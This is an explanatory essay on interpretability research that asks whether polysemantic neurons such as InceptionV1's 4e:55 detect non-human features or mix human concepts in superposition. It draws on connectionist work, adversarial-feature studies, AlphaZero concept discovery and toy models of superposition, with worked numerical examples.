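# Polysemantic neurons: non-human features, or mixtures of human concepts in superposition?

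## A neuron that fired for cats and cars, and four ways to read it

A polysemantic neuron is a unit in an artificial neural network that responds to inputs people would consider unrelated. Such neurons occur in both image classifiers and language models, and researchers disagree about what they are. The most famous example is neuron 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1 (usually written 4e:55), an image classifier trained by Google researchers. It fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI essay that proposed studying networks one neuron and one connection at a time, presented it as a serious obstacle to that approach.

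Two methods reveal what a neuron responds to. In feature visualization, a program starts from an arbitrary image and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the neuron's output. Everything in the finished picture is there because it made the neuron fire more, and Olah and colleagues value the method for establishing this causal link. The other method is to run many ordinary photographs through the network and look at the ones that make the neuron fire most strongly. These photographs, called dataset examples, can show a second kind of input that the synthetic picture missed.

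For 4e:55, feature visualization produced the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. Olah and colleagues concluded that the neuron was responding to these separate things, "not some subtle shared feature" of cats and cars.

That conclusion has weaker support than the essay's best-supported claims. Olah and colleagues offered seven lines of evidence for a family of neurons that detect curves. For example, they rotated photographs and saw one detector stop firing as the detector for the next orientation took over. They also found a curve-detecting procedure in the weights, and they closely imitated the original neurons by setting weights by hand. *Zoom In* reports no such analysis of the weights around 4e:55. The pictures are good evidence that several different-looking things excite the neuron, but it is harder to tell from pictures whether those things share a property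 that people wouldn't recognise in them.

### Neurons, directions and features

A neuron, in the sense used here, is one hidden unit of a network, a unit that belongs neither to the input nor to the output. On a given input its output is a single number, its activation. To compute it, the network multiplies each number arriving from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function f:

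a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

In InceptionV1, f is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. (The network repeats the calculation at many positions in the image, so strictly there is one activation per position.)

A made-up neuron has three inputs: a cat-face detector with weight 1, a shiny-metal detector with weight 1, and a grass detector with weight −0.5. Its bias is −0.5. For a photograph of a cat on a lawn, the detectors have the values 2, 0 and 1, so the activation is 2 + 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1. For a car on an empty street, the values are 0, 1.5 and 0, and the activation is also 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. For an empty lawn, the values are 0, 0 and 2, which give a sum of −1.5 that the ReLU turns into 0. Later layers could not distinguish the cat picture from the car picture using this neuron's activation alone.

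Later layers, however, receive the activations of every neuron in the layer. Together, these activations form a vector, or list of numbers. A direction is a fixed pattern of activation across many neurons, also written as a vector. To find how strongly an input activates a direction, one multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. If a layer has two neurons with activations 1 and 2, the direction (0.8, 0.6) has the value 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 2. A single neuron is a direction along one axis, such as (1, 0).

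A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, whether or not humans have a word for it. One of the three main claims of *Zoom In* is that features correspond to directions, and often to individual neurons. Its glossary defines a feature more loosely, as any function that assigns a number to an input, and uses "meaningful feature" only for one that responds to an "articulable property", such as the presence of a curve or a floppy ear. By that definition, a property that nobody could put into words would not count as meaningful, however much the network relied on it.

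Responding to several different-looking things does not by itself make a neuron polysemantic. InceptionV1 has neurons that respond to dog heads facing left and to dog heads facing right. Olah and colleagues traced how the network detects the two cases along separate pathways and then joins them, and they count the result as a legitimate detector of dog heads in any pose. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons in artificial neural networks* describes a more striking case from CLIP, a later vision system, in which one neuron responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Few people would call these inputs unrelated, since the word "spider" connects them. Such a neuron is "multifaceted", and the glossary of *Zoom In* treats polysemantic neurons as multifaceted neurons whose cases are unrelated. Someone has to judge whether the cases are related, and so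 far people have done this by looking at examples.

In many cases the judgement seems easy. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) show another InceptionV1 neuron that seems to respond to dog noses and metal poles, "and maybe boats". They also show a neuron in the language model GPT2-Medium that responds to commas in lists, adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and some prepositions. They say Nguyen and colleagues (2016) and Olah and colleagues (2017) were perhaps the first to identify such neurons explicitly in image classifiers. Neuroscientists had already found similar cells in the brain, and call this property "mixed selectivity".

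### Microfeatures

The idea that a unit might stand for something other than an everyday concept is older than these networks. It comes from connectionism, a movement in cognitive science that flourished in the 1980s and modelled the mind with networks of simple units. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) contrasted two ways for such a network to store knowledge. In a local representation, each entity has its own unit. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many units stands for each entity, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many entities. On one view of distributed networks, a single active unit represents a "microfeature" of the entity.

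Their example is a network that stores facts about apes. The patterns for chimpanzee, gorilla and gibbon share one part, while another part contains the microfeatures that distinguish chimpanzees from the other apes. When the network learns that chimpanzees like onions, the weight changes also affect the shared part, so it predicts that gorillas like onions too. That prediction is weaker if the network also learns that gibbons don't. A unit in the shared part is active for several animals and doesn't stand for any single one.

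Hinton and colleagues preferred units like this because they are efficient. Suppose a network must record the position of a point in a k-dimensional space, and each of n units switches on when the point falls within its zone of radius r. They showed that larger zones record the position more accurately. The set of active units changes each time the point crosses the edge of a zone, and large overlapping zones have more edges in any given stretch, so accuracy grows in proportion to n·rᵏ⁻¹. In a six-dimensional space, doubling the radius multiplies the accuracy by 2⁵, or 32, even though each unit alone locates the point less precisely. The scheme fails when many points are present at once, because the pattern of active units no longer shows which combination of points produced it. It therefore needs sparsity, meaning that only a few of the many possible features are active on any one input.

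They applied the idea to words, which have no space for the zones to cover. In one of their designs, a network converts a word's spelling into its meaning through a middle layer of "word-set" units. Each unit switches on for every word in some set, such as all the four-letter words with a certain beginning, and then sends input to every element of meaning (which they call a "sememe") that occurs in any of those words. The word *cat* switches on several of these units, each of which also stands for many other words, but only the sememes of *cat* are sure to receive input from all the active units.

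An unwanted sememe can slip through by chance, and Hinton and colleagues calculated how often. Let p be the share of words whose meaning contains a given sememe, w the number of words in each set, and u the number of active word-set units. The chance that none of the other w − 1 words in one set contains the sememe is (1 − p)ʷ⁻¹, and in that case the set blocks it. The sememe gets through only if every active set fails to block it, which happens with probability

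f = (1 − (1 − p)ʷ⁻¹)ᵘ

With p = 0.01, sets of 20 words and 10 active units, f is about 2.5 in 100 million. Together, 10 units that each respond to 20 words can therefore identify a single word almost without error.

A researcher who knew only what the words meant would call a word-set unit polysemantic, even though a simple spelling rule picks out its words. Hinton and colleagues required such a rule. They ruled out the set of all words meaning "nice", for example, because no simple test on the letters identifies those words.

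They also trained a small network of this type, with 20 middle units and 20 words, until it was right 99.9% of the time. Removing one middle unit typically caused a few more errors on several words, whereas a local scheme would have lost one word entirely. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of them it produced the exact meaning of another word. Each unit in this simulation typically contributed to several words, although the meanings were random patterns and the task was tiny.

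Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, asked the general question of what a unit's value means. He rejected the most straightforward answer, that each unit means roughly what a word means, which he called the conceptual unit hypothesis. His argument starts from the fact that a unit only takes a weighted sum and applies a nonlinear function. Traditional artificial intelligence programs could use symbols with simple, word-like meanings because they performed elaborate operations on them. A network has only simple operations, so if it is to do anything as hard as answering questions, the complexity must lie in what its units represent.

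Smolensky proposed instead that conscious concepts correspond to "complex patterns of activity over many units", with each unit taking part in many such patterns. The units themselves are subconceptual. His example was a model by Rumelhart and McClelland that learned the past tenses of English verbs. A person describing the task would speak of "go" and "went", but the model represents "go" as a large pattern over fine-grained features of sound, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness".

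Linguists know that feature, though most speakers of English don't. Smolensky acknowledged that the model's builders took its features from existing theories of sound, and he considered this a weakness of the approach. He saw "no systematic or general answers" to the question of what kinds of features a network would arrive at if it trained its own hidden units. He also said that he was formulating the connectionist position and leaving its scientific merits to be argued elsewhere. So neither work shows that trained networks contain features without a human description. Both give reasons why a unit need not match a word, but they leave open whether such a unit matches a finer property, a useful grouping of items, or something nobody has a term for.

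### The observation and its best-known explanation

Polysemanticity is an observation, based on human judgment, about how neurons respond. Superposition is the hypothesis that they respond this way because the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The two terms often appear together and are easy to confuse.

Olah and colleagues used the word "superposition" for what happens to a car feature in a different part of InceptionV1. A neuron in layer 4c combines window detectors at the top of its field of view with wheel detectors at the bottom, and they regarded it as a pure car detector. They found no equally pure successor in the next layer, where the network had spread the car feature over several neurons that seemed to be mainly dog detectors. They took this as a sign that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate", since the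 network already had a clean car neuron and mixed it with others anyway. They explained the mixing as a way to save neurons. A later layer can still recover the dog feature as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

The car circuit is better evidence for superposition than 4e:55 because the car feature has its own neuron in one layer and shares neurons with other features in a later one. But the circuit doesn't show that the later layer holds more features than it has dimensions, because nobody had counted the features.

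Neurons can also be polysemantic when a layer has enough neurons for all its features. For example, a layer of two neurons whose activations can be positive or negative could represent just two features, one along the direction (0.8, 0.6) and the other along (0.6, −0.8). These directions are at right angles, so each feature can be read out without interference from the other. But the first neuron has an activation of 0.8 when the first feature is present and 0.6 when the second is, so anyone who studied that neuron alone would report that it responds to two unrelated things. Black and colleagues explain that a network can give every feature a direction at right angles to the rest unless it has more features than neurons, in which case the directions must overlap and interfere, so that each active feature causes a false signal in the readout of others.

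Whatever the cause, mixed neurons make a network hard to study by following its connections. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them combines 25 connections that nobody can examine one at a time. In 2020 they hoped to "unfold" a network into pure features, or to train networks without mixed neurons. Much of the field then switched from neurons to features learned by separate tools. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives three reasons for the switch, the first being the observation that neurons fire on unrelated inputs.

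### Four readings

There are at least four accounts of what a neuron like 4e:55 is doing.

The neuron may detect a non-human feature, a single property that cat faces and car fronts share and that the network uses as one property. People would see two unrelated things because the property has no short description in human concepts.

Neuron 4e:55 may be a compressed mixture. On this reading, the network represents cat faces, car fronts and many other ordinary concepts as overlapping directions, and 4e:55 contributes to several of them because there are too few neurons for each concept to have its own. The meaning then belongs to the directions, and the neuron is just one of the axes along which they have a component.

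Human concepts such as "cat face" and "car front" may reflect the method of analysis as well as the network. A tool that rewrites activations as a list of separate concepts will return such a list whether or not the network uses those concepts, and the people who label the results have only human words to choose from.

The neuron may instead have one readable meaning that researchers missed because their tools were weak or they chose their examples poorly. Cammarata took this view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026, writing that the field had misread the evidence *Zoom In* made famous.

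The non-human feature and missed meaning accounts both treat the neuron as a genuine unit of the network that detects one thing, but they differ on whether a human can name it. *Zoom In* describes some early neurons in InceptionV1 that were once hard to assign to either account. They confused Olah and colleagues until they noticed that each neuron responds to fine, rapidly changing detail on one side of its field of view and to smooth, slowly changing areas on the other. That combination is a useful sign of an object's edge when the background is out of focus. It had no existing name, so they called the neurons high-low frequency detectors.

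## The view that such neurons carry non-human features

High-low frequency detectors turned out to have a short description. On the non-human reading, the property that 4e:55 detects has none, and "cat faces, car fronts and cat legs" is just a list of the cases that people recognise. The argument has three premises:

1. Training rewards a network for correct predictions. It gives no extra reward for using properties that people have names for.
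2. Whether two inputs are related is an observer's judgement, which depends on the properties the observer knows about.
3. A neuron's output on any input is one number, so later layers receive its response to a cat and its response to a car as the same signal.

If the premises hold, 4e:55 may be no stranger than a neuron that fires for dogs of every breed. It would group inputs that are useful to group, even though we have no name for the grouping.

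It is easy to accept that things can seem unrelated to one observer and related to another. Someone who knew diamonds and pencil lead only by sight would call them unrelated, while a chemist would know that both contain carbon. Similarly, the words grouped by one of Hinton and colleagues' word-set units may look unrelated to someone who doesn't know the unit's simple spelling rule.

The premise about later layers needs qualifying, because they can sometimes distinguish between the inputs that activate a polysemantic neuron. The made-up neuron with cat, metal and grass inputs had the same activation for a cat as for a car, so it would affect any later unit in the same way in both cases. But if cats always produced activations between 1 and 2, and cars between 5 and 6, a later unit with a weight of 1 and a bias of −4 would respond to cars but not to cats. Later layers also receive other neurons'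 activations, and some of those neurons may respond only to cats.

Defenders of the view can fairly reply that separate information about cats elsewhere in the layer doesn't show that 4e:55 is a mixture. A network could have one neuron for dogs in general and others for particular breeds, and the breed neurons wouldn't prove that the dog neuron was a mixture. Whether 4e:55 is a mixture depends on what later layers do with its output, which only experiments can settle.

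### Three definitions of a feature

How much the argument proves also depends on what counts as a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues considered three definitions and didn't fully commit to any of them.

The broadest definition counts any function of the input as a feature. Under this definition, the non-human reading of 4e:55 is trivially true, because every neuron computes some function of the input. Elhage and colleagues objected that some functions seem more basic than others. "Cat" and "car" look like two features, whereas "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" look like mixtures of them. The features that interested them also formed reliably across networks, which an arbitrary function would not.

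A narrower definition counts only properties that people can understand. Elhage and colleagues rejected it because it would make non-human features impossible by definition. Their example was AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold. If AlphaFold learned an important chemical structure that helped it make predictions but that people did not yet understand, it would be odd to deny that the structure was a feature.

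"Toy Models of Superposition" treats a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron. Curve detectors qualify because they appear in many kinds of vision networks. This definition allows for features that have no human name, and it also makes the non-human view testable. If larger and larger image classifiers kept developing a single neuron for cat faces and car fronts, that would be a reason to count the combination as a feature. If they developed separate neurons for cats and cars instead, 4e:55, which responds to both, would seem to mix two features because its network was too small to have a neuron for each.

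Elhage and colleagues called the definition "slightly circular". In a footnote, they wrote that they expected any given feature to get its own neuron in a large enough network, provided that some features matter more than others, but that even an enormous network might leave a large share of its features without one. The definition is therefore of little help with features that researchers have seen only in mixed form. If researchers found no neuron that responded only to cats in a larger network, the network might still be too small.

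### Predictive patterns that people miss

Experiments on adversarial examples support the premise about training. These are images altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many such alterations work by changing patterns that help to classify ordinary photographs. They wrote that classifiers use any signal that improves their accuracy, and that the presence of "a tail" is "no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature".

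They made the idea precise for a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is a function f that assigns a number to each image x, scaled so that its average is zero. It is useful if it tends to agree with the label, which means that the average of y·f(x) is positive:

E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an adversary makes the most harmful permitted change δ to every image:

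E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Suppose a faint texture gives y·f(x) an average of 0.5, and an invisible change to an image can lower the value by 1. The texture is useful because it helps classify unaltered images. But an adversary who makes this change to every image brings the average down to −0.5, and the texture then points to the wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues call such a feature non-robust.

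To find out whether such features exist in real photographs, they built a training set that looked entirely mislabelled. They chose a target class for each photograph and altered the photograph imperceptibly until an ordinary trained classifier assigned it to that class. Then they replaced the correct label with the target class, so a picture that anyone would still recognise as a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these photographs alone and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones. If the alterations had been meaningless noise, the new classifier would have learned nothing useful from them.

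On CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten classes, the new classifier was right 63.3% of the time when the target classes were random, compared with 95.3% for a classifier trained normally. On Restricted ImageNet, which has larger photographs, the figures were 87.9% and 96.6%. Some visible information may have leaked into these results, and Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by Gabriel Goh that found a small amount of leakage. They also ran a harder version in which every class had one fixed target, so that all the dogs might have the label "cat". Any visible features the classifier learned would then lower its test score, because they would lead it to call real dogs cats. It still scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on Restricted ImageNet.

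The patterns also seem to be properties of the photographs, not just of one network. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network architectures on the relabelled images. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original classifier. They concluded from results like these that no explanation of a model can be both faithful and meaningful to people while the model relies on such features. This conclusion fits the non-human view well.

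Later work has confirmed the main result but found that it doesn't explain all adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the two relabelling experiments on CIFAR-10 and got accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4%. They also found adversarial examples that use no predictive pattern. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and checked whether alterations that fooled the original also affected the copies. About half of the alterations that succeeded under the weakest attacks barely changed the copies' outputs, though this was true of almost none under stronger attacks. When they designed alterations to have little effect on the copies and trained new classifiers on those, accuracy was 11.3% and 7.8%, about the same as guessing among ten classes.

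A neuron's strange response can come from a real pattern in the data or from an accident of one network's weights, and it looks equally strange in both cases. Comparing separately trained copies of the network helps distinguish the two.

People may be able to describe a feature they fail to notice. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of recognisable things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Someone who knew where to look could describe such a feature. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are fully useful, because fully useful features should be enough on their own to learn good representations from. Elhage and colleagues suggested that useful non-robust features might instead be an artifact of superposition. That explanation would have to account for why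 these features help a new network classify unaltered photographs.

### Chess concepts that grandmasters could learn

Another kind of evidence comes from AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, which became stronger than any human by playing against itself, without training on human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its neural network for concepts that human players lack.

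AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's activations along the continuation it preferred (z⁺) and along worse ones (z⁻). They looked for a vector v for which v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step. Among the vectors that met this condition, they chose the one with the smallest sum of the absolute values of its entries, which favours vectors with few non-zero entries. Such a vector represents something that the preferred continuation has more of than the alternatives.

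Schut and colleagues filtered the vectors in two stages. First, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, the student, on positions that exemplified one concept and tested it on further positions of the same type. They compared it with students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept only the vectors that they could reconstruct better from the activations produced by AlphaZero's own games than from those produced by human games, which removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors.

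Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the remaining concepts. Each attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and 24 of 51 afterwards, and all four improved. The largest gain was from 0 to 5 out of 12, and the smallest was from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

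The numbers are small, and Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. They also acknowledge that the solutions may have primed the grandmasters to look for counterintuitive moves in general, in which case the grandmasters could have improved without learning any particular concept. The study used a comparison group to guard against this for the student networks, but had none for the grandmasters.

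One of the concepts comes closer to a non-human feature than anything in the image experiments. In one of its puzzles, White moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance, which makes a queen sacrifice work several moves later. In another, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn sacrifice that goes against ordinary principles of king safety. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear what the two have in common from AlphaZero's perspective. Yet a single vector picked out both, and the grandmaster who studied the concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four new ones. The concept had no ready name, but evidently a human could learn it. That was almost guaranteed, because the filters had removed any concept the student network couldn't learn from examples.

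*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human chess concepts can also be read accurately from the trained network, although nothing in its training encouraged human-like play. Training that rewards only results can therefore still lead to human concepts, presumably because some of them describe the game well. Such training makes non-human features possible, but it gives no reason to expect one in any particular neuron.

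*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) appears to favour the non-human view more strongly. It examined a different chess network, with 270 million parameters and 18 layers, using probes, which are simple models trained to read a concept from activations. Probes for six human concepts, such as control of the centre, reached up to 85% accuracy in the early layers but typically only 50–65% by layer 15. The paper describes the deeper representations as "alien", which goes beyond the evidence. Low accuracy on human concepts doesn't show that the deep layers represent non-human ones, because those layers may have discarded information that the network no longer needed to choose a move.

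The work on non-robust features and the AlphaZero study both support the premise that networks use predictive properties people haven't noticed, but neither is about polysemantic neurons or shows that such neurons detect these properties. Ilyas and colleagues tested whole classifiers and didn't ask which neurons respond to the patterns they found. Schut and colleagues studied directions across many neurons, and treated mixed responses as a fault to avoid. They compared each preferred line of play with several worse ones, partly to reduce the chance of finding a "polysemantic" vector.

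### A neuron that computes a relation

On another version of the view, a neuron that responds to two concepts represents how they combine. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, gives the example of a neuron in a language model that responds to both "late" and "party". It may be computing something about the relation between them, such as "fashionable", while "late" and "meeting" would combine into "problematic". Claflin suggests that networks use the same neurons to store both which concepts are present and what they mean in combination.

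Four texts could distinguish the relational reading from a simple mixture: one with neither concept, one with only "late", one with only "party", and one with both. A mixture should respond to either concept alone, but a neuron for fashionable lateness should need both. The relational reading doesn't fit 4e:55, because that neuron fires for a cat even when the picture has no car, so there is no relation between the two to compute.

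Even a neuron that needs both concepts may not represent anything as rich as "fashionable". Suppose a unit has a weight of 1 for each concept and a bias of −1. If each concept has the value 1 when present and 0 when absent, the unit's activation is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. The unit detects that the two concepts occur together. A researcher would need further evidence that later layers use this to represent a new meaning.

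Claflin uses the "late" and "party" neuron only as an illustration and doesn't test it. The experiments use OpenLLaMA-3B, a language model with about three billion parameters. They also use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few learned units, or latents. Claflin then trained a second model to predict what the autoencoder had missed. It could use latents one at a time or multiply them in pairs, and only the products could capture a relation beyond the separate concepts. The second model reduced the error by 23.4%, but the products supplied just 4.5% of that improvement. In another version, which trained all the parts together, the products alone achieved 16.5% of the total improvement with 3% of the parameters.

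Claflin also looked for a unit that combines formality with emotion, and selected the latent most sensitive to the test texts from 7,500 in a second autoencoder. Altering its value changed the model's word preferences, and the changes differed from the sum of a formality effect and an emotion effect (p = 0.027). This is some evidence that a network can represent combinations separately from their parts. However, the result comes from one learned latent selected for its sensitivity, so it doesn't show how many polysemantic neurons work this way.

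### What the view has to predict

A property that nobody can describe is compatible with any observation. If 4e:55 turned out to fire for teapots as well, a defender of the view could add teapots to the list and maintain that the property had covered them all along. The view is testable only if its defenders predict which new inputs will activate the neuron, and which will not, before anyone runs them through the network.

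The prediction also has to be more accurate than the rule "cat or car". For example, it could identify images with neither a cat nor a car that will activate the neuron, or the cats and cars that won't. It should also work better for 4e:55 than for an arbitrary sum of two unrelated neurons, which nobody would call a feature even though it too has a definite response to every image.

The word-set units and the high-low frequency detectors both pass this test because their rules are short enough to state, and anyone who knows the rule can predict what will activate them. But by the usual definition, a feature with such a rule isn't non-human. A defender of the view seems to have to propose a property that nobody can test, since any property people can describe would be ruled out in the same way.

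The chess study suggests a way around this problem, since the prediction need not be in words. In that study, a vector was used to select new positions, and grandmasters who had seen examples did better on positions they hadn't seen. For 4e:55, a researcher could train a small network only on pictures of cats to predict how strongly each picture activates the neuron, then test it on pictures of cars. If cats and cars activate the neuron through one shared property, the network's predictions should also work for cars. If the neuron merely combines two detectors, there is much less reason to expect this, although the researcher would have to rule out trivial similarities such as brightness or object size in the frame.

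Comparing separately trained networks would provide another test. If neurons that respond to both cats and cars appeared in many of them, the pairing would be harder to dismiss as an accident. This alone wouldn't prove that the neurons carry a non-human feature, because cats and cars rarely appear together, and different networks might use fewer neurons by combining the same pair.

Schut and colleagues came closest to making the required prediction, for directions in AlphaZero. Neither they nor Ilyas, Elhage, Claflin and their colleagues made one for a polysemantic neuron. Neuron 4e:55 may therefore still carry a non-human feature, but there is no direct evidence that it does.

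## The view that such neurons are compressed mixtures: the argument from toy models

The compressed-mixture reading has a better-developed theory than the non-human one. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, trained small networks whose features they knew in advance, and some of these networks formed mixed neurons. These toy models explain why a network might mix unrelated features and when it won't. It is harder to show that they explain neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, because nobody has a list of that network's features.

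### A network that stores more than it has room for

The simplest toy model only stores numbers and reads them back. Its input x is a list of n numbers, each giving the strength of one feature, as if a much larger network had a separate neuron for every feature and x recorded their activations. The toy model squeezes the list into m hidden values, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct it:

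h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of weights with m rows and n columns. Column i, written Wᵢ, is the direction of feature i in the hidden layer. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, so the model reads each feature back along the same direction used to store it, then adds a bias and applies the ReLU. If only feature j is active, the output for feature i is ReLU((Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ). When i and j differ, any output above zero is interference.

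Training reduces the squared error, weighted by an importance Iᵢ for each feature:

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

The sum runs over all features and all training inputs. A floppy-ear feature would have high importance in a classifier that has to tell many dog breeds apart. Elhage and colleagues generated the inputs at random, setting each feature to zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise to a value between 0 and 1.

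"Toy Models of Superposition" compares versions of a small model with and without a ReLU, each with 20 features and five hidden values. The version without the ReLU stored the five most important features at right angles to one another and did not store the other 15. The version with the ReLU did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them, in overlapping directions. The less important features overlapped first, and at high sparsity all of them did.

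The ReLU matters because it changes the cost of overlap. When a single feature i is active at full strength, the loss, added up over every choice of i, is

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

The first sum shrinks as the model reconstructs the active feature better. The second adds up the false signals for all the other features. Without the ReLU, the second sum would contain the square (Wⱼ·Wᵢ)², and every overlap would increase the loss. The ReLU turns the false signal from a negative overlap into zero, so that overlap adds nothing to the loss. A negative bias lets the ReLU do the same for a small positive overlap.

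Two features and one hidden value are enough to show this. If the weights are 1 and −1, then h = x₁ − x₂. ReLU(h) recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) the second, as long as they aren't active together. If both equal 1, h is 0 and neither is recovered. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated how well this works when each feature is independently present with probability p. The ReLU readout explains a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is about 95% for p = 0.05 and 99% for p = 0.01. The best linear readout explains exactly half, however rare the features are. A researcher who tested this network with only a linear tool could therefore conclude that it represents both features poorly.

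### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues found that the model, given five features and two hidden values, arranged the features as a pentagon once each was zero 90% of the time. In an idealised version, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, every direction has a squared length of 1.447, and every bias is −0.447. Neighbours overlap by 1.447 × cos 72° = 0.447. Features that aren't neighbours are 144 degrees apart and overlap by 1.447 × cos 144° = −1.171.

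Suppose only feature 1 is active, with the value 1. Its output is 1.447 − 0.447 = 1. Each neighbour gets 0.447 − 0.447 = 0. The two remaining features get −1.171 − 0.447 = −1.618, which the ReLU turns into 0. The model has stored five features in two numbers and recovered this input exactly.

If features 1 and 3 are both active at 1, each suppresses the other because they are 144 degrees apart. The output for each is 1.447 − 1.171 − 0.447 = −0.171, which becomes 0. Feature 2 lies between them and receives a false signal from both, so its output is 0.447 + 0.447 − 0.447 = 0.447. The output therefore includes feature 2, which was absent from the input, but neither of the features that were present.

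| Active at 1 | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Features 1 and 2 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Features 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The arrangement helps only if such collisions are rare. If each feature is independently active 5% of the time, about 10% of the inputs with any active features have two or more, compared with about 84% if each is active half the time. The alternative is to store two features perfectly and guess the average value of the other three. When all five features matter equally and are always either 0 or 1, the pentagon's expected squared error at 5% activity is about 0.03, compared with 0.14 for the alternative. At 50% activity, the pentagon does worse, with an error of 1.51 compared with 0.75.

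The negative bias distorts the reconstruction of a feature even when that feature is active alone. A feature with a strength of 0.5 is reconstructed as 0.28, and one below about 0.31 is reconstructed as zero.

The results from trained models matched this reasoning. When the five features were always active, the model stored only the two most important ones. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five. Elhage and colleagues also trained a smaller model with two features and one hidden dimension, varying the sparsity and the importance of the second feature. Depending on these settings, the model ignored the second feature, used the whole dimension for it, or stored both features in that dimension. It switched abruptly between these solutions as the settings changed.

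Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI replicated the basic results. Redwood also found that the boundaries between the solutions look quite different with other activation functions. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) reproduced the abrupt switch in the ordinary toy model but not in mixture-of-experts versions, which send each input to only some of their parts. With the same total number of parameters, those versions packed in fewer features per dimension, and the more experts they had, the less the features overlapped. How much a network compresses therefore depends on its architecture as well as on how sparse the features are.

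### From overlapping directions to mixed neurons

The pentagon model has overlapping features, but it can't show that neurons become polysemantic, because its hidden axes are arbitrary. Rotating all the directions in W by the same angle doesn't change the outputs, which depend on W only through the overlaps in WᵀW. If feature 1 points along the first axis, the five features contribute 1.20, 0.37, −0.97, −0.97 and 0.37 to the first hidden value. After a rotation of 90 degrees, they contribute 0, −1.14, −0.71, 0.71 and 1.14. Feature 1 goes from having the largest effect on that value to having none, so a list of what "neuron 1" responds to would reflect the choice of axes.

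A nonlinear function in the hidden layer changes this, because it acts on each axis separately and a rotated version would no longer compute the same thing. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis, and usually reserve the word "neuron" for them. Their next model therefore has a ReLU in both places:

h = ReLU(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

They trained it with ten features and five neurons. When each feature was active at least half the time, every neuron represented one feature, and the model ignored the other five. When features were active somewhat less often, three neurons still represented one feature each, while the other two shared three features in a kind of binary code. When features were active 4% of the time or less, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, so each feature had its own pair and each neuron responded to four features.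 The scheme resembles Hinton and colleagues' word-set units, where only a combination of units identifies a word.

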